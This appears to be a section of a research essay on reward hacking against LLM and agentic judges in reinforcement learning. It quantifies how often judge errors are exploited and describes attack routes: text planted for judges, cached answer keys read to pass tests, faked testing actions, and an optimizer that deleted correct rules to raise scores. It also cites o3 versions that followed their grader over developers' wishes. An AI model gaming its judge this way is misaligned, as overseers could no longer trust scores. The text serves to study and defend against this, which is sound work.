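Consider a hypothetical policy that produces 256 responses per step, 2% of which contain a particular pattern. A developer gives the judge a tool that cuts its false-positive rate for that pattern from 0.6 to 0.1. The exposure falls from

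256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1

to

256 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.5

rewarded responses per step.

In the main runs, each exploited pattern received between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began. Accumulating 300 rewards would take about 100 steps at a constant 3.1 rewards per step, and nearly 600 at 0.5. These estimates are rough because the rate rises as training reinforces the pattern. But the step at which exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, which suggests that cutting exposure to a sixth would delay exploitation about sixfold. A developer who stopped after 300 steps, as Lyu and colleagues did, might see no exploitation and wrongly conclude that the judge was safe.

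The delay could be permanent for some patterns. Training reinforces a pattern on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other responses. If the judge accepts 20% of responses overall, a pattern it accepts 10% of the time will usually become less common. But on problems the policy almost never solves, a 10% acceptance rate may still be above average.

Fixing one weakness also leaves the others in place. When the researchers repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern exploited first, the policy exploited a different pattern after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. A tool that makes one kind of error impossible would probably also cause only a short delay, unless the remaining errors were much harder to find.

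These experiments used a small policy, which limits how far the results apply to larger ones. A more capable policy may find exploits outside the 14 patterns, and the exposure of an unknown pattern cannot be calculated. But it would also solve more problems legitimately, which would reduce the advantage of cheating.

Larger models may also reason about the judge itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They found that later versions increasingly did what they believed their grader rewarded, even when they believed that users or developers wanted something else.

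### What tools add to the attack surface

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues treat tampering with a judge's evidence as a separate class from exploiting its biases. Agentic reward models are exposed to both kinds of hacking.

False retrieved text can mislead a judge, as the altered tool results misled Themis. A policy that only writes answers usually cannot edit the web, though training could still draw it towards claims that search results misleadingly support. A computer-use agent can mislead the judge more directly by leaving text in a file that the judge later opens.

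A correct generated checking program reduces a forbidden pattern's exposure to zero, but a faulty one that always accepts the pattern raises its exposure to the maximum. In the hypothetical example, the pattern would then earn 5.1 rewards per step, more than it did before the developer added the tool.

The reference answers behind a check can be wrong too. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions to raise the score. The rewriting model deleted correct legal-compliance rules to make the results match one corrupted label. The system used prompt optimization rather than reinforcement learning, but both keep whatever raises the measured score.

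A policy that acts in an environment can also read or alter what the judge relies on. In another of Wahi's cases, agents found cached answer keys and passed every test, although their true pass rate was 68%. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, treats the code under test as potentially hostile. Its verifiers rebuild the program from source, run it under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or change the reward, and stop the agent's processes before calculating a score. The designers also attacked the verifiers during development. An agentic judge that runs a policy's code or inspects its computer needs similar protection.

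A judge can rely too heavily on tool messages. VeriCUA's Judge, for example, usually defers to the Probe. Errors can do as much damage as false findings. In one of Wahi's prototypes, the optimizer replaced a judge's scoring instructions with meaningless text. The judge stopped producing ratings, and the surrounding software silently recorded a middling score instead. Because that score happened to be close to the human average, the measured error fell and the system kept the broken instructions.

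A record of tool use may also mislead a judge. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that a policy could repeat pointless actions to persuade the judge that it had tested and corrected its work. As a defence, the paper proposes fixed checks that can lower the reward but never raise it, so the policy gains nothing by triggering them.

### Accurate judgements that reverse an update

A tool can raise a judge's average accuracy without making it a better reward for GRPO, because GRPO trains on score differences within a group of rollouts. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, and two rollouts satisfy 12 of them while two others satisfy 11. Judge A wrongly credits three criteria for every rollout, which leaves the differences unchanged. Judge B makes one mistake per rollout, but it misses a criterion in each of the better two and wrongly credits one in each of the others, so the worse pair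 scores higher.

| | Criteria credited | Accuracy | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 12, 12, 11, 11 | 100% | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Judge A | 15, 15, 14, 14 | 85% | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Judge B | 11, 11, 12, 12 | 95% | −1, −1, +1, +1 |

Judge B gets 95% of its judgements right but trains the policy in the wrong direction, whereas the less accurate Judge A gives the policy the right update because its errors cancel out.

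*AgentOmnia* (2026), a framework from Huawei Cloud for training agents, therefore assesses a candidate reward model with five measures:

1. accuracy on individual criteria, calculated separately for basic and advanced ones so that easy checks cannot hide failures on hard ones
2. how well it preserves the true ranking of the rollouts within each group
3. how often it gives an advantage the right sign
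4. how closely the sizes of the advantages match the true ones
5. how consistent its scores are when it judges the same rollout again

A reward model must reach a minimum on every measure as well as scoring well overall. Judge B would fail the second and third.

These measures suit tool-using judges particularly well. If a search service is down for a whole group, every rollout may lose the same credit and the advantages may not change. If the search times out only for long answers, the policy could learn to write short ones, even if the number of errors is the same. Search results that change between calls would also lower the fifth measure. However, the measures require trusted scores for several rollouts of the same task, and developers need to repeat the assessment as the policy changes.

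### The search for a direct test of tools

A direct test would train the same policy against the same judge, once with tools and once without, and compare both rewards with an independent measure throughout training. No published experiment appears to do all of this, but two come fairly close.

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges while training Qwen3-VL-8B to use a computer. CUAJudge reads many screenshots together. SeekJudge first turns the recording into a written timeline, then selects single screenshots and asks focused questions about them for up to eight rounds. OS-Themis uses several agents to assess the recording. Unlike VeriCUA, none of the three inspects the live computer.

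Every rollout received one verdict from the judge and another from OSWorld's test scripts. The table shows how much the two pass rates rose over 75 training steps, averaged over three kinds of task. The last column gives the success rate on held-out tasks, averaged over the evaluations run during training.

| Judge | Rise according to the judge (points) | Rise according to the scripts (points) | Unconfirmed rise (points) | Held-out success (%) |
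|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 31.6 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 25.6 |

The CUAJudge results show why hacking has to be tracked over time. CUAJudge passed fewer rollouts than the scripts did at the start, but its pass rate was 17.7 points higher by the end. The small unconfirmed rise with OS-Themis is less impressive because the policy improved little by either measure. SeekJudge had both a small unconfirmed rise and the best held-out result, which was similar to the 30.2% achieved by training on the scripts.

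Closer inspection may have helped SeekJudge. In a separate test, Wan and colleagues gave CUAJudge the decisive screenshot along with more and more others from the same recording, and the share of its acceptances that were correct fell from 56% to 45%. A judge that examines one screenshot at a time avoids this problem.

But the training comparison does not isolate that advantage. SeekJudge uses a model trained specifically for judging and gives graded rewards, while the other two judges only pass or fail a rollout. The researchers also set SeekJudge's scoring formula using about 1,000 rollouts labelled by the same kind of script that later measured the hacking. Some of the unconfirmed rise may not be hacking, since scripts sometimes reject successful attempts.

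*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes using three kinds of judge to train a model to build web pages. Two were static and could see only source code and fixed screenshots. The third was interactive. A planner wrote a list of actions, software carried them out on the rendered page, and a judge scored the record of what happened.

The policies trained with static judges learned to write longer and longer code, which raised the scores those judges gave them. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. This is the most direct evidence that a tool-using judge can prevent one form of reward hacking during training.

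It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the interaction. The interactive judge rewards how the page behaves, not its source code, so adding code is less likely to raise the reward. A static judge that ignored the source might also have resisted this exploit. Stable length also rules out only one kind of hacking, since a policy could learn to build pages that respond well to the planned clicks but fail elsewhere.

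The training experiments with CoRe, Argos and VeriCUA did not directly test tools either. Such a test would also need to keep the judge's instructions and reward scale the same, and run long enough to distinguish a policy that cannot exploit the judge from one that has not done so yet.
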